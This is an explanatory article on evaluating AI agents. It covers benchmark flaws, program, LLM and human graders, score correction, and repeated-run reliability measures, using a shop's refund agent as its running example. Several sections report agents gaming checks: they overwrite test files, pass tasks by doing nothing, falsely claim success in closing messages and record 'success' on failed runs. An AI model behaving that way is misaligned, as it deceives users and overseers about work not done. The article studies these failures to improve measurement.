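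Tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing raise scores, while wrong answers in the answer key lower them, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound test. Outcome validity means that a passing grade reflects a completed task. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven fell short on outcome validity and seven on task validity. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the work. In OSWorld, which tests computer use, changes to websites after its release broke 13 of the 46 tasks in one section and lowered a leading agent's score there by 28 percentage points.

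Some of their checks take little enough work that any team can do them. The shop can run an agent that does nothing and see what it scores. It can write a script that carries out the agreed solution to each case and confirm that the script passes. It can also inspect any easy case that every version of the agent fails, since the case itself may be faulty.

Programming benchmarks have similar problems, even though code should be easier to grade because tests can run it. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects, and an agent passes a task if its change satisfies tests that it can't see. Three experts reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each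 of these tasks, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description left out. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that weren't in the description. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two other issues that the original programmer fixed at the same time. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model struggled with, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the roughly 82 flawed tasks still make up 16% of it.

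OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after estimating that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken. Leading models had reached 80.3% on it. If the estimate is right, the tasks they passed included broken ones that made up at least 10% of the benchmark. Some of these passes are due to weak tests, which an incomplete solution can satisfy.

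### Passing the tests and doing acceptable work

Even a sound test covers only part of what people want. METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written changes for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, so METR scaled the models' results to that baseline, counting a 34% approval rate as 50%. After this adjustment, approval was still about 24 percentage points below the test scores on average. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

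Many of the rejections concerned style or the project's conventions, which a team might class as low-severity failures. But maintainers also found changes that broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem. The gap was about the same when METR counted any change that was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR doesn't interpret the result as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests, and found an exception in only one of the 27 tasks it checked. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, although OpenAI looked at the tasks most likely to be flawed. If the tests failed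 more acceptable changes than METR thought, the true gap is smaller.

The shop can measure its own gap in the same way. It could mix 100 agent runs that met every written criterion with 100 requests that clerks handled, hide who handled each one, and ask experienced staff which ones they would have been happy to send. The approval rate for the clerks' work gives the baseline, and the staff's reasons for rejecting agent runs could become new criteria.

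## How to check whether a run was correct

Once a team has defined success, it needs a way to tell which runs met the definition. This is harder when the evidence arrives late. A compiler and tests can check a coding agent's work as soon as it finishes, but an AI insurance agent may repeat an error many times before the first loss reveals it.

Refunds fall in between. A program can check in a second whether £40 left the shop's account, but the shop may never learn whether the kettle was really cracked. Complaints would be biased evidence, because a genuine customer who is refused a refund will probably write again, but a fraudster who receives one won't.

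A grader can be a program, a language model or a person. Pan and colleagues asked developers of deployed agents which of these they used. Of the 31 who answered, 23 (74%) used people, 16 (52%) used language models, known as LLM judges, and 13 (42%) used rules such as syntax checks. Respondents could choose several methods, and 12 of the 16 who used an LLM judge also used people. Pan and colleagues suggest that rules are less common because agents do work that needs nuanced judgement. That is probably part of the reason. A program also often needs a known right answer to compare with, and 15 of the 20 teams they interviewed had no benchmark to supply one.

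### Programs that inspect the end state

To grade a test run of the kettle request, a program first resets a copy of the shop's database. The agent handles the request, and the program then compares the ledger and the other records with the agreed end state. This check takes almost no compute and always gives the same result on the same data, but writing one for every task takes a lot of work. According to *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), this is why benchmarks for phone agents increasingly use LLM judges instead.

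A new request in production has no agreed answer, so a program can check the run only against rules that hold for every request. For example, it can confirm that no refund exceeds the order price and that every email announcing a refund has a matching ledger entry, but it can't determine whether the customer deserved the refund.

An end-state check also doesn't examine the steps the agent took. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) ran three models four times on each tau-bench task and used GPT-5 to search the transcripts for six kinds of violation, such as breaking the policy, misstating it or claiming an action that never happened. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that passed the benchmark contained at least one violation, depending on the model and the field. When these runs were counted as failures, GPT-5's own success rate on the retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%,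 and Mistral Large 3's fell from 68% to 16%.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs in which GPT-5 had reported violations and confirmed about 94% of them. They did not check the runs that GPT-5 had cleared, so the true share of runs with violations could be higher. But they also counted an unanswered question the same as a forbidden refund.

Programs can also check parts of an agent's route. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk with seven tools and a fixed procedure, scripted correct runs, and inserted a single fault into each copy of them. A checker with eight rules caught every refund without an eligibility check, every wrong amount, every made-up product code and every run that stopped early. It raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. It missed every run in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy, and every reply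 with an invented promise, because no rule covered them. A stricter rule that required a fixed sequence of tools caught the missing policy lookups, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real model that the original rules had passed.

The shop should therefore use programs to check whatever is recorded as structured data, including amounts, cards and whether the identity check came before the payment. Most of what the agent writes to customers needs a human or a language model to grade it.

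### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the criteria and some record of the run, and returns a verdict, usually with a reason. It takes a few seconds per run and doesn't need a separate program for each task. Its published accuracy ranges from excellent to nearly useless, largely because the studies asked judges to do very different things.

Four studies compared judges with human labels. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 as a judge of agents that follow written skill instructions. *iPrefBench* (2026) and Wang and colleagues covered agents that operate phones, and *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) covered agents that use tools for airline service and other work. Some report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

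| Study | What the judge decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *SkillForgeBench* | 941 single criteria | 96%, kappa about 0.90 |
| *iPrefBench* | Single criteria in 100 runs | 95.7%, kappa 0.89 |
| *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* | 73 single subgoals | Kappa 0.84 to 0.92, counting ambiguous cases as agreement |
| Wang and colleagues | Success or failure of 931 whole runs | 76% to 91%, depending on the model and method |

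Judges do best when they decide one explicit criterion at a time, but a run may involve many criteria. If a run has ten criteria, and a judge is right on each 96% of the time with independent errors, it gets all ten right only about two-thirds of the time. Long runs are also harder to judge. Agents that operate a computer can take hundreds of steps, and *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out that a judge has to assess each step in light of the steps that led to it.

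Wang and colleagues found that a plain prompt with a sample of screenshots judged runs as well as or better than most purpose-built methods. Changing the model often mattered more than changing the method. One method judged 80% of runs correctly with Qwen2.5-VL and 91% with GPT-5 mini.

A judge can have high agreement and still never catch one kind of fault. Mohammadi gave a small open model, Qwen2.5 14B, only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The model could not detect faults that leave the reply unchanged, such as a refund without the eligibility check. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in four such categories, but it flagged the same runs just as often without the fault. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

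Even then, the judge rarely compared the reply with the record. One reply ended with a claim that the agent had cancelled a linked subscription, which appeared nowhere else in the run, and the judge passed it with a stated confidence of 92%. It caught 9 of 50 invented promises, and 8 of those 9 had the same wording. Larger models may well do better. Any team can repeat the test on its own judge by inserting a fault into correct runs and comparing the verdicts on the original and altered versions. Failures that occur naturally may be harder to catch. When a model drove the agent, a rerun of the step-by-step judge caught only 6 of the 13 failures that the rules had found.

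A judge can also detect a problem but have no suitable way to report it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. In 100 generated conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects and the automatic quality gate reported none. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and ignored the judge's scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. It filed 113 of its 114 notes about carts and order confirmations under "brand voice", because its scoring form offered only the categories intent, brand voice and personalisation.

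Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the defects, which were then lost at the form and the gate. This may overstate how well the judge detected defects. It wrote notes on 57% of conversations, whereas two people who labelled a sample of 80 found defects in 19% and 11%. Many of the notes were therefore probably false alarms.

### False reports of completion

Agents that fail a task often report that they have completed it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) collected 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. Nearly half of the failed airline and retail runs, or about one in ten of all runs in those two fields, ended with a message claiming success. Across all fields, the share of failed runs that claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action should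 have worked instead of checking that it had. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the result, the share was only 3%. This suggests that independent checks may help, but a single field with 15 such cases is not enough evidence to be sure.

Advani counted a run as a false success if it failed the benchmark and its closing message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled" and did not admit failure. Human reviewers checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5% of them. Some of these agents may still have done what they claimed, but failed the benchmark for another reason or because of a faulty answer key like those in the original tau-bench.

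Judges were bad at catching these runs. Advani tried five models, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with several prompts. The best combination rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The judges appeared to treat confident language as evidence of success, and giving them the full task specification did not help. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

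A simple classifier trained on word frequencies did much better. If staff could review 10% of runs, it would send them 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of the runs it sent would be false alarms. But the classifier learns the vocabulary of one field, so when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, it was only slightly better than the best judge. The shop needs neither the classifier nor a judge to check its most important claim, because a program can look for the refund in the ledger.

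Agents can also pass a check without doing the task. For example, agents could pass impossible airline tasks by doing nothing, or programming tasks by overwriting the test files. A grader should therefore not rely on anything the agent can write. Advani also examined AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps in which some agents record their own result in a database. Older models such as GPT-4o recorded "success" in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs. In the shop, the agent similarly reports its own result in the email to the customer and in any note it adds to the customer's file.

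A team can accidentally encourage this kind of gaming by rewriting the prompt until the judge's score rises, since it may only be finding wording that the judge scores higher. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) cites two related results from model training. Optimising a model against a fixed automatic grader eventually makes the model's real results worse while the score keeps rising, and training on human feedback can make people accept more wrong outputs.

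### People

People can look things up, recognise a case that the policy doesn't cover and explain what went wrong. Researchers also measure judges against the labels that people agree on. But human review is expensive. Checking every refund decision would cost the shop £4,000 a day.

Human labellers also make more mistakes than their role suggests. Wang and colleagues had graduate students label phone-agent runs using a video of each run, and pairs of students agreed on 88.4% of runs on average. If their errors were independent, each student was right about 94% of the time, only slightly more often than the best judge at 91%. Zhang and colleagues had two people label 80 ordering conversations. One reported defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In seven of their eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect. The person who reported 9 therefore missed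 at least 6 of the 15 conversations with real defects.

Experiments on other kinds of inspection suggest that careful people miss more errors when they are tired and when errors are rare. Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes people who watched a clock hand for two hours, looking for occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people looking for tools in images resembling luggage scans missed about 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the same holds for reviewing runs, reviewers will miss a larger share of an agent's errors as the agent improves and its errors become rarer.

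Over-trust can be a larger problem than either. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The effect may be smaller for refund requests, which are easier to read than mammograms, but a clerk who sees "approved, 97% confident" above a case is in a similar position.

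The shop can limit these effects by keeping review sessions short and hiding the judge's verdict from reviewers. It can also mix in old runs with known faults, which makes faults less rare and lets the shop measure how many each reviewer misses.

### Validating a judge and correcting its score

Before relying on a judge, the shop should compare its grades with people's. *Skill Coverage* (2026) describes a sensible procedure. Two people independently label a sample of runs, which shows whether the criteria are clear enough to apply consistently. The judge then grades the same runs. The researchers freeze its prompt and use it on the remaining runs only after checking that its grades agree with the people's.

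In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 runs using exactly the information the judge had, without seeing its verdicts. This compares the judge with people fairly on the same task, but it can miss errors that neither can see. If both see only the final reply, for example, neither can tell that the agent skipped an identity check, and the judge could easily pass the test. The shop's reviewers should therefore see the full record of the run, even if the judge sees less.

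Overall agreement is a poor measure of a judge when most runs are correct. Suppose that 86% of the refund agent's runs are correct, and that the judge accepts 98% of correct runs and rejects 60% of incorrect ones. It agrees with people on 93% of runs but still accepts 40% of the incorrect ones. A judge that accepted every run would agree with people on 86%. The shop therefore needs to measure both sensitivity, the share of correct runs that the judge accepts, and specificity, the share of incorrect runs that it rejects.

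With these figures the shop can correct the judge's score. The judge's accepted runs consist of the good runs that it rightly accepts and the bad runs that it wrongly accepts:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge accepts 90% of runs, the true success rate is (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.58, or about 86%. On 2,000 requests, about 1,724 runs are good and 276 are bad. The judge accepts 1,690 of the good runs and 110 of the bad ones, so about 6% of the runs it accepts are wrong.

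Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity as well as in the score. If the shop had measured those two figures on 100 good and 100 bad runs, its 95% interval would be about 81% to 93%. If people instead graded 200 randomly chosen runs without a judge, the interval would be about 81% to 91%.

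So if the shop only wants a success rate, this judge doesn't save it any human labels. Lee and colleagues found the same for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers. But correcting a judge's scores can be worthwhile when the judge is good and the task is clear. On an easier benchmark, corrected scores from GPT-4.1 mini were more precise than human labels alone.

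*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. The correction also works poorly for very reliable agents. Suppose the shop wants to confirm that 995 runs in 1,000 are correct. Only five of those 1,000 runs would be bad, but the example judge would wrongly reject about 20 good ones. If the shop then estimated the judge's sensitivity at 97.5% instead of 98%, the corrected success rate would exceed 100%.

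A new version of an agent may also make mistakes that are easier or harder to spot than the previous version's. Li compared judges' verdicts with test results for 35 coding agents and found that judges accepted a larger share of the changes that failed the tests when stronger agents wrote them. When Li used figures from the previous version to correct a new version's scores, the error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

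This happens because the correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which magnifies any change in the judge's behaviour. Suppose the shop's new agent is correct in 90% of runs, but its errors are subtler and the judge rejects only half of them. The judge's raw score rises 3.2 points, from 90% to 93.2%, while the score corrected with the old figures rises 5.5 points, from 86.2% to 91.7%. The true improvement is 3.8 points, so here the correction makes the comparison worse. The shop should have people label runs of the new version before it corrects the score again.

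### Dividing the work between a judge and people

Seven of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use a judge while the agent is operating, and all seven combine it with human review. The judge scores its confidence in each final response. Responses that score above a set threshold go through automatically, and experts review the rest. People also check a sample of the responses the judge passed, for example 5%.

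With the example judge, about 200 of the shop's 2,000 requests would go to experts each day, and people would sample another 90 from the 1,800 that passed. At £2 each, these 290 checks would cost £580, compared with £4,000 for checking all 2,000. The experts would see about 166 of the 276 bad runs. The sample would find only five or six of the other 110, so more than 100 wrong runs a day would still get through. A higher threshold would stop some of them but give the experts more work, and it wouldn't have stopped the invented subscription that a judge passed with 92% confidence.

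The sample is much more useful for measurement. In a month, people would check about 2,700 passed runs, enough to estimate their error rate to within about one percentage point. If the experts also record which of their cases were correct, the shop can combine the two groups to get the overall success rate directly, without the correction formula. The labels also always come from runs of the agent now in use. The result still depends on how many faults the reviewers catch. If they miss 40% of them, and the less observant person in the ordering study missed at least that share, a 6% error rate among the passed runs will look like less than 4%.

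## How to measure whether an agent succeeds every time

A grader decides whether one run was correct, but the shop's agent will get nearly the same request repeatedly. If ten customers report a cracked kettle on the same day, all ten should get the same treatment. To check this, the shop has to run one request many times and count the successes.

### Why identical requests produce different runs

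A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same output.

In practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

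A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the additions differently for small and large batches, which changes their order. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server. If two tokens are almost equally probable, heavier traffic can therefore change which one the model outputs. Many engineers had attributed the changes in order to graphics chips, whose parallel calculations can finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on such a chip and got exactly the same result each time.

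An agent's results can also vary because it uses tools. The payment service may time out, a search may return documents in a different order, or someone may update the policy between runs.

Small differences between runs also grow, because each step builds on what is already in the prompt. One different word can lead to a different search, and then to a different plan. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents token by token and found that the runs often diverge within the first few percent of the text.

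Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied where runs diverge in a deployed agent that answers questions about product documentation. They ran each of 739 questions ten times and compared every pair of answers to the same question. About a quarter of the pairs differed in substance. In 44% of those pairs, the runs first diverged in how they searched, often only in how many searches the agent launched at the start. For example, when asked about usage reports, it began with four searches in one run and three in another. In 18% of the pairs, the searches matched and only the final answer differed. In 185 of those pairs, the answers directly contradicted each other.

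These percentages depend on similarity thresholds that the researchers chose. Still, they suggest that developers could remove some variation by keeping choices such as the number of searches constant. Gupta and colleagues propose this but haven't tested it.

### What deterministic inference fixes

Software can avoid the rounding problem by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines shows how to rewrite the three kinds of operation that need this, with some loss of speed. A company that rents a model can't make this change itself and has to rely on the provider to make it.

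If the harness also records what every tool returned, developers can replay Tuesday's failed kettle refund exactly, change one sentence of the prompt and see whether the failure goes away. That would make the debugging problem from the first section much easier to solve.

A deterministic agent that wrongly refuses a refund will refuse it every time it receives the same request. Its answer is guaranteed to repeat only when the text is exactly the same, so an agent that handles a tidily worded request may still fail when a customer writes "kettle came cracked, money back pls". Deterministic inference can also give a tester false confidence, because a hundred identical passes provide no more information than one, and the shop would learn more by testing a hundred rewordings of the request.

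Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for either. Across the models and harnesses that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, scores varied at least as much between runs at temperature zero as at the recommended settings. One coding model, DeepSWE-preview, also solved far fewer tasks at zero (20.4%) than at its recommended temperature (31.4%), apparently because some randomness helped it find solutions. Another model, Devstral 2, did about equally well at both settings.

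### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Suppose the shop runs one request n times and the agent succeeds c times. Three measures are common. In the formulas, C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero if b is larger than a.

- pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds: c / n
- pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

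Suppose the agent gets the kettle refund right in 6 of 8 runs. There are 56 ways to pick three of those runs, and in 20 of them all three are successes, so pass^3 is estimated at 20/56, or about 36%. Because only two runs failed, every selection of three includes at least one success, so pass@3 is estimated at 1. However, an agent with a true success rate of 75% would fail all three runs about once in every 64 sets of three.

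Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that estimating pass^3 as (6/8)^3, or 42%, overestimates it on average, because this calculation can count one successful run several times. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time has a true pass^2 of 25%. If it runs a request twice, it will have no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time, and two successes a quarter of the time. Squaring the observed success rate gives 0%, 25% and 100% in these cases, for an average of 37.5%. The formula above gives 0%, 0% and 100%, which averages to the correct 25%.

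Milletarì and Kundu also warn against applying these formulas to an overall average. The correct method is to calculate the measure for each task and then average the results. For example, two agents could both have a pass@1 of 90%. If the first always succeeds on nine-tenths of the tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^8 is 90%. If the second has a 90% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%. Raising the overall 90% to the eighth power would give 43% for both.

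Each agent would mishandle about 200 of the shop's 2,000 daily requests. Pass^8 measures how often an agent succeeds on all eight attempts at the same request. On eight different requests drawn at random, both agents have the same 43% chance of making no mistakes. Most customers ask only once, so pass@1 is still the best single measure of how many of them the agent will fail.

The shop can work out which requests the predictable agent always gets wrong and send those to staff. It can't do this with the erratic agent, because any request might fail, and two customers with the same cracked kettle might get different answers.

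Retrying helps only the erratic agent, whose pass@8 is almost 100%. It also requires a way to recognise the successful attempt, and the failed attempts must do no harm. A coding agent can try eight times and keep the change that passes the tests. A high pass@k is of little use to the shop, because it can't send eight payments and keep only the right one.

Repeating a test set doesn't broaden the range of tasks it covers. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the average success rate. The correct figure was 7.3 points, because only 20 different tasks represented all those an agent might meet.

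### How much scores change between runs

Most published scores for agents come from one run per task. Bjarnason and colleagues tested how reliable such scores are on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

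The standard deviation was typically around 1.5 points, so a team that ran the same agent twice would see the scores differ by two points or more about a third of the time. Developers often announce improvements of that size. The shop's own scores would vary even more, because random variation averages out less over 200 requests than over 500.

In the same runs, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The remaining 37.4% of tasks were solved in some attempts but not others, so their result in a single test would depend partly on luck.

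*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of chance differences between runs with the effect of design choices. The agents had to find and operate specialist scientific software, for example to predict how RNA molecules fold. The researchers tried 432 configurations per task, varying the amount of information, reasoning, self-checking and time, and using three sizes of Qwen3.5 model. Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variation in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. The rest came from changing the configuration or from differences that the configurations shared with the task.

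That share depends on how widely the researchers vary the design, so it would differ in another study. If they had compared only similar configurations, luck would have accounted for a larger share. Their practical findings may generalize better. What the developers told the agent about the task mattered more than the size of the model or the time allowed. Asking the agent to verify its answer had little effect on whether it did so, but giving it a dedicated verification tool changed its behaviour considerably.

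The documentation agent that Gupta and colleagues studied is closer to the shop's case, since it was already in use. They counted a run as a success if the agent retrieved the page known to contain the answer, which it did in 61.5% of runs. Over ten runs per question, it found the page at least once for 69.4% of questions and all ten times for 50.9%.

The gap of 18.5 points looks alarming, but the figures also show that the agent is much more predictable than erratic. If every question had a 61.5% chance in every run, the agent would find the page ten times out of ten for fewer than 1% of questions. Instead it always found the page for about half of the questions, never found it for 31%, and was inconsistent on the remaining 18.5%. So a team that wanted to improve this agent should probably start with the 31%, where repeated runs would only repeat the failure. (Some of those may not be failures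 at all, because another page could contain the same answer.)

### The Princeton reliability study

Success rates leave out much of what people expect from a reliable system. Rabanser and colleagues measured agents on four dimensions of reliability drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used the 26 airline tasks from tau-bench that remained after the audit of its answer key. The other benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

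The researchers then made conditions harder. They reworded each task in five ways, including typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They injected faults such as timeouts into a fifth of tool calls, and they renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

| Dimension | What the researchers measured | Change over the two years |
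|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether five identical runs have the same outcome, route and cost | Little |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives faults, new formats and rewording | Already high for faults and formats; modest gains for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches success | Better calibration; mixed results at telling successes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Fewer violations |

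The main formulas are simple. In the first one, p is the share of a task's five runs that succeed:

- outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)^2
- robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1
- predictability = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)^2, where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure
- overall reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3

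Outcome consistency is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that approves the same refund in three of five runs scores only 0.04. The predictable agent described above would score 1 and the erratic one about 0.64, given enough runs. (Five runs are few, and even an agent that decided by tossing a coin would average about 0.2.)

The full consistency score gives equal weight to outcome, route and cost. The route score is the average of two scores, one comparing which actions the agent takes in each run and the other comparing their order. Suppose the refund agent reads the order before the policy in one run and after it in another. The actions match perfectly, but two of the four are in different positions, so the order score is 0.5. This difference matters little to the shop as long as the identity check comes before the payment.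 Rabanser and colleagues accept that users may drop measures that don't suit their work.

The predictability formula rewards an agent for being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence scores 0.79. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which cases to check. If it reported 95% on the cases it got right and 30% on the others, it would score 0.97.

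The safety score, described earlier, is not part of this average.

Accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Agents usually chose the same kinds of action from run to run but varied the order.

Faults and new data formats caused few problems, but some models had much more trouble with reworded requests. Rewording did more harm on GAIA than on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because the airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading matters less than it does on the open web.

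Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's models. But on the airline tasks, most models' confidence still gave almost no indication of which runs had succeeded. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could distinguish successful runs from failed ones, and only modestly. This is a problem for a business that wants its agent to handle cases where its confidence is high and pass on the rest. Recent models also broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model.

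Outcome consistency counts reliable failure the same as reliable success, so a weak model can score very well on it. Suppose an old model always solves the same 20% of tasks and always fails the rest. Its outcome consistency is 1. A new model always solves 60% and has an even chance on each of the other 40%. Its consistency is only 0.6, yet it succeeds every time on three times as many tasks. A flat trend in consistency therefore doesn't mean that agents have stopped getting better at succeeding every time. Pass^5 would measure that improvement more directly.

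### Does enough capability make these measures redundant?

One view is that separate measures of reliability are a distraction, because whatever makes models more capable will eventually make them reliable too. A model that is always right is also always consistent, and it can assign full confidence to every answer and still be perfectly calibrated.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, and that agents are nowhere near it on realistic work. They expect agents to keep falling short because developers write harder benchmarks as models improve. Until agents are perfectly accurate, two with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter a great deal to their users, as the predictable and erratic agents do.

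In spring 2026, *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues) tested agents on 106 office tasks across 23 real business applications. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9% of the available partial credit but completed only four tasks (3.8%). Most of the tasks take more than 100 steps, and newer models may do much better.

The objection is partly right, however, because a highly accurate agent can't be very inconsistent. If an agent's pass@1 is 60%, its pass^8 could be anything from 2% to 60%, so the shop learns a lot by measuring it. At a pass@1 of 90%, the range is 43% to 90%. At 99%, it is only 92% to 99%, and for many purposes a team could skip the extra runs.

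The range widens again when an agent handles the same kinds of request many times. An agent with a pass@1 of 99.9% could get anywhere from 37% to 99.9% of the kinds of request right 1,000 times in a row. A shop that receives the same few complaints all year needs to know where its agent falls in that range, because near the top the failures are concentrated in a few kinds of request that it can fix, while near the bottom they occur occasionally across all of them.

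The argument from harder benchmarks is less convincing for a company whose agent does a fixed job. Researchers will always be able to write tasks that agents fail half the time, but a refund request will be no harder in 2028 than it is now. If models keep improving, an agent could become reliable enough at that job while the benchmarks still show large gaps.

The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models are more consistent. Bjarnason and colleagues gave models five attempts at each task. Of the tasks Devstral 2 solved at least once, it solved 64% all five times, compared with 29% for the weaker DeepSWE-preview. The two models used different harnesses, so the model may not explain the whole gap. The Princeton finding that small models are often just as consistent seems to contradict this result, but some of that consistency probably comes from failing the same tasks every time.

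Training can also improve reliability without extending what a model can do. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on business tasks. Its pass@1 rose by 4 to 15 points in the five fields they tested, which included retail and banking support, but its pass@5 did not clearly improve overall. The training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already solve sometimes, a benefit that a team looking only at pass@5 would have missed.

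In banking support, the average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but the rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those drops will be noise, but before switching models, the shop would still want to check whether the new one does worse on the cracked kettle case.

The objection is right that capability and reliability tend to rise together on a fixed task, but they don't rise at the same speed or in every respect. For now, a team should still run its agent repeatedly, because that is the only way to find out how reliable it has become.

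### The limits of two benchmarks

The Princeton results may not apply to other agents. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a narrow part of what agents do. The airline set has only 26 tasks, so solving one more raises a model's accuracy by almost four percentage points. Differences between individual models on that set therefore deserve little weight, though the broad trend across 15 models is more trustworthy.

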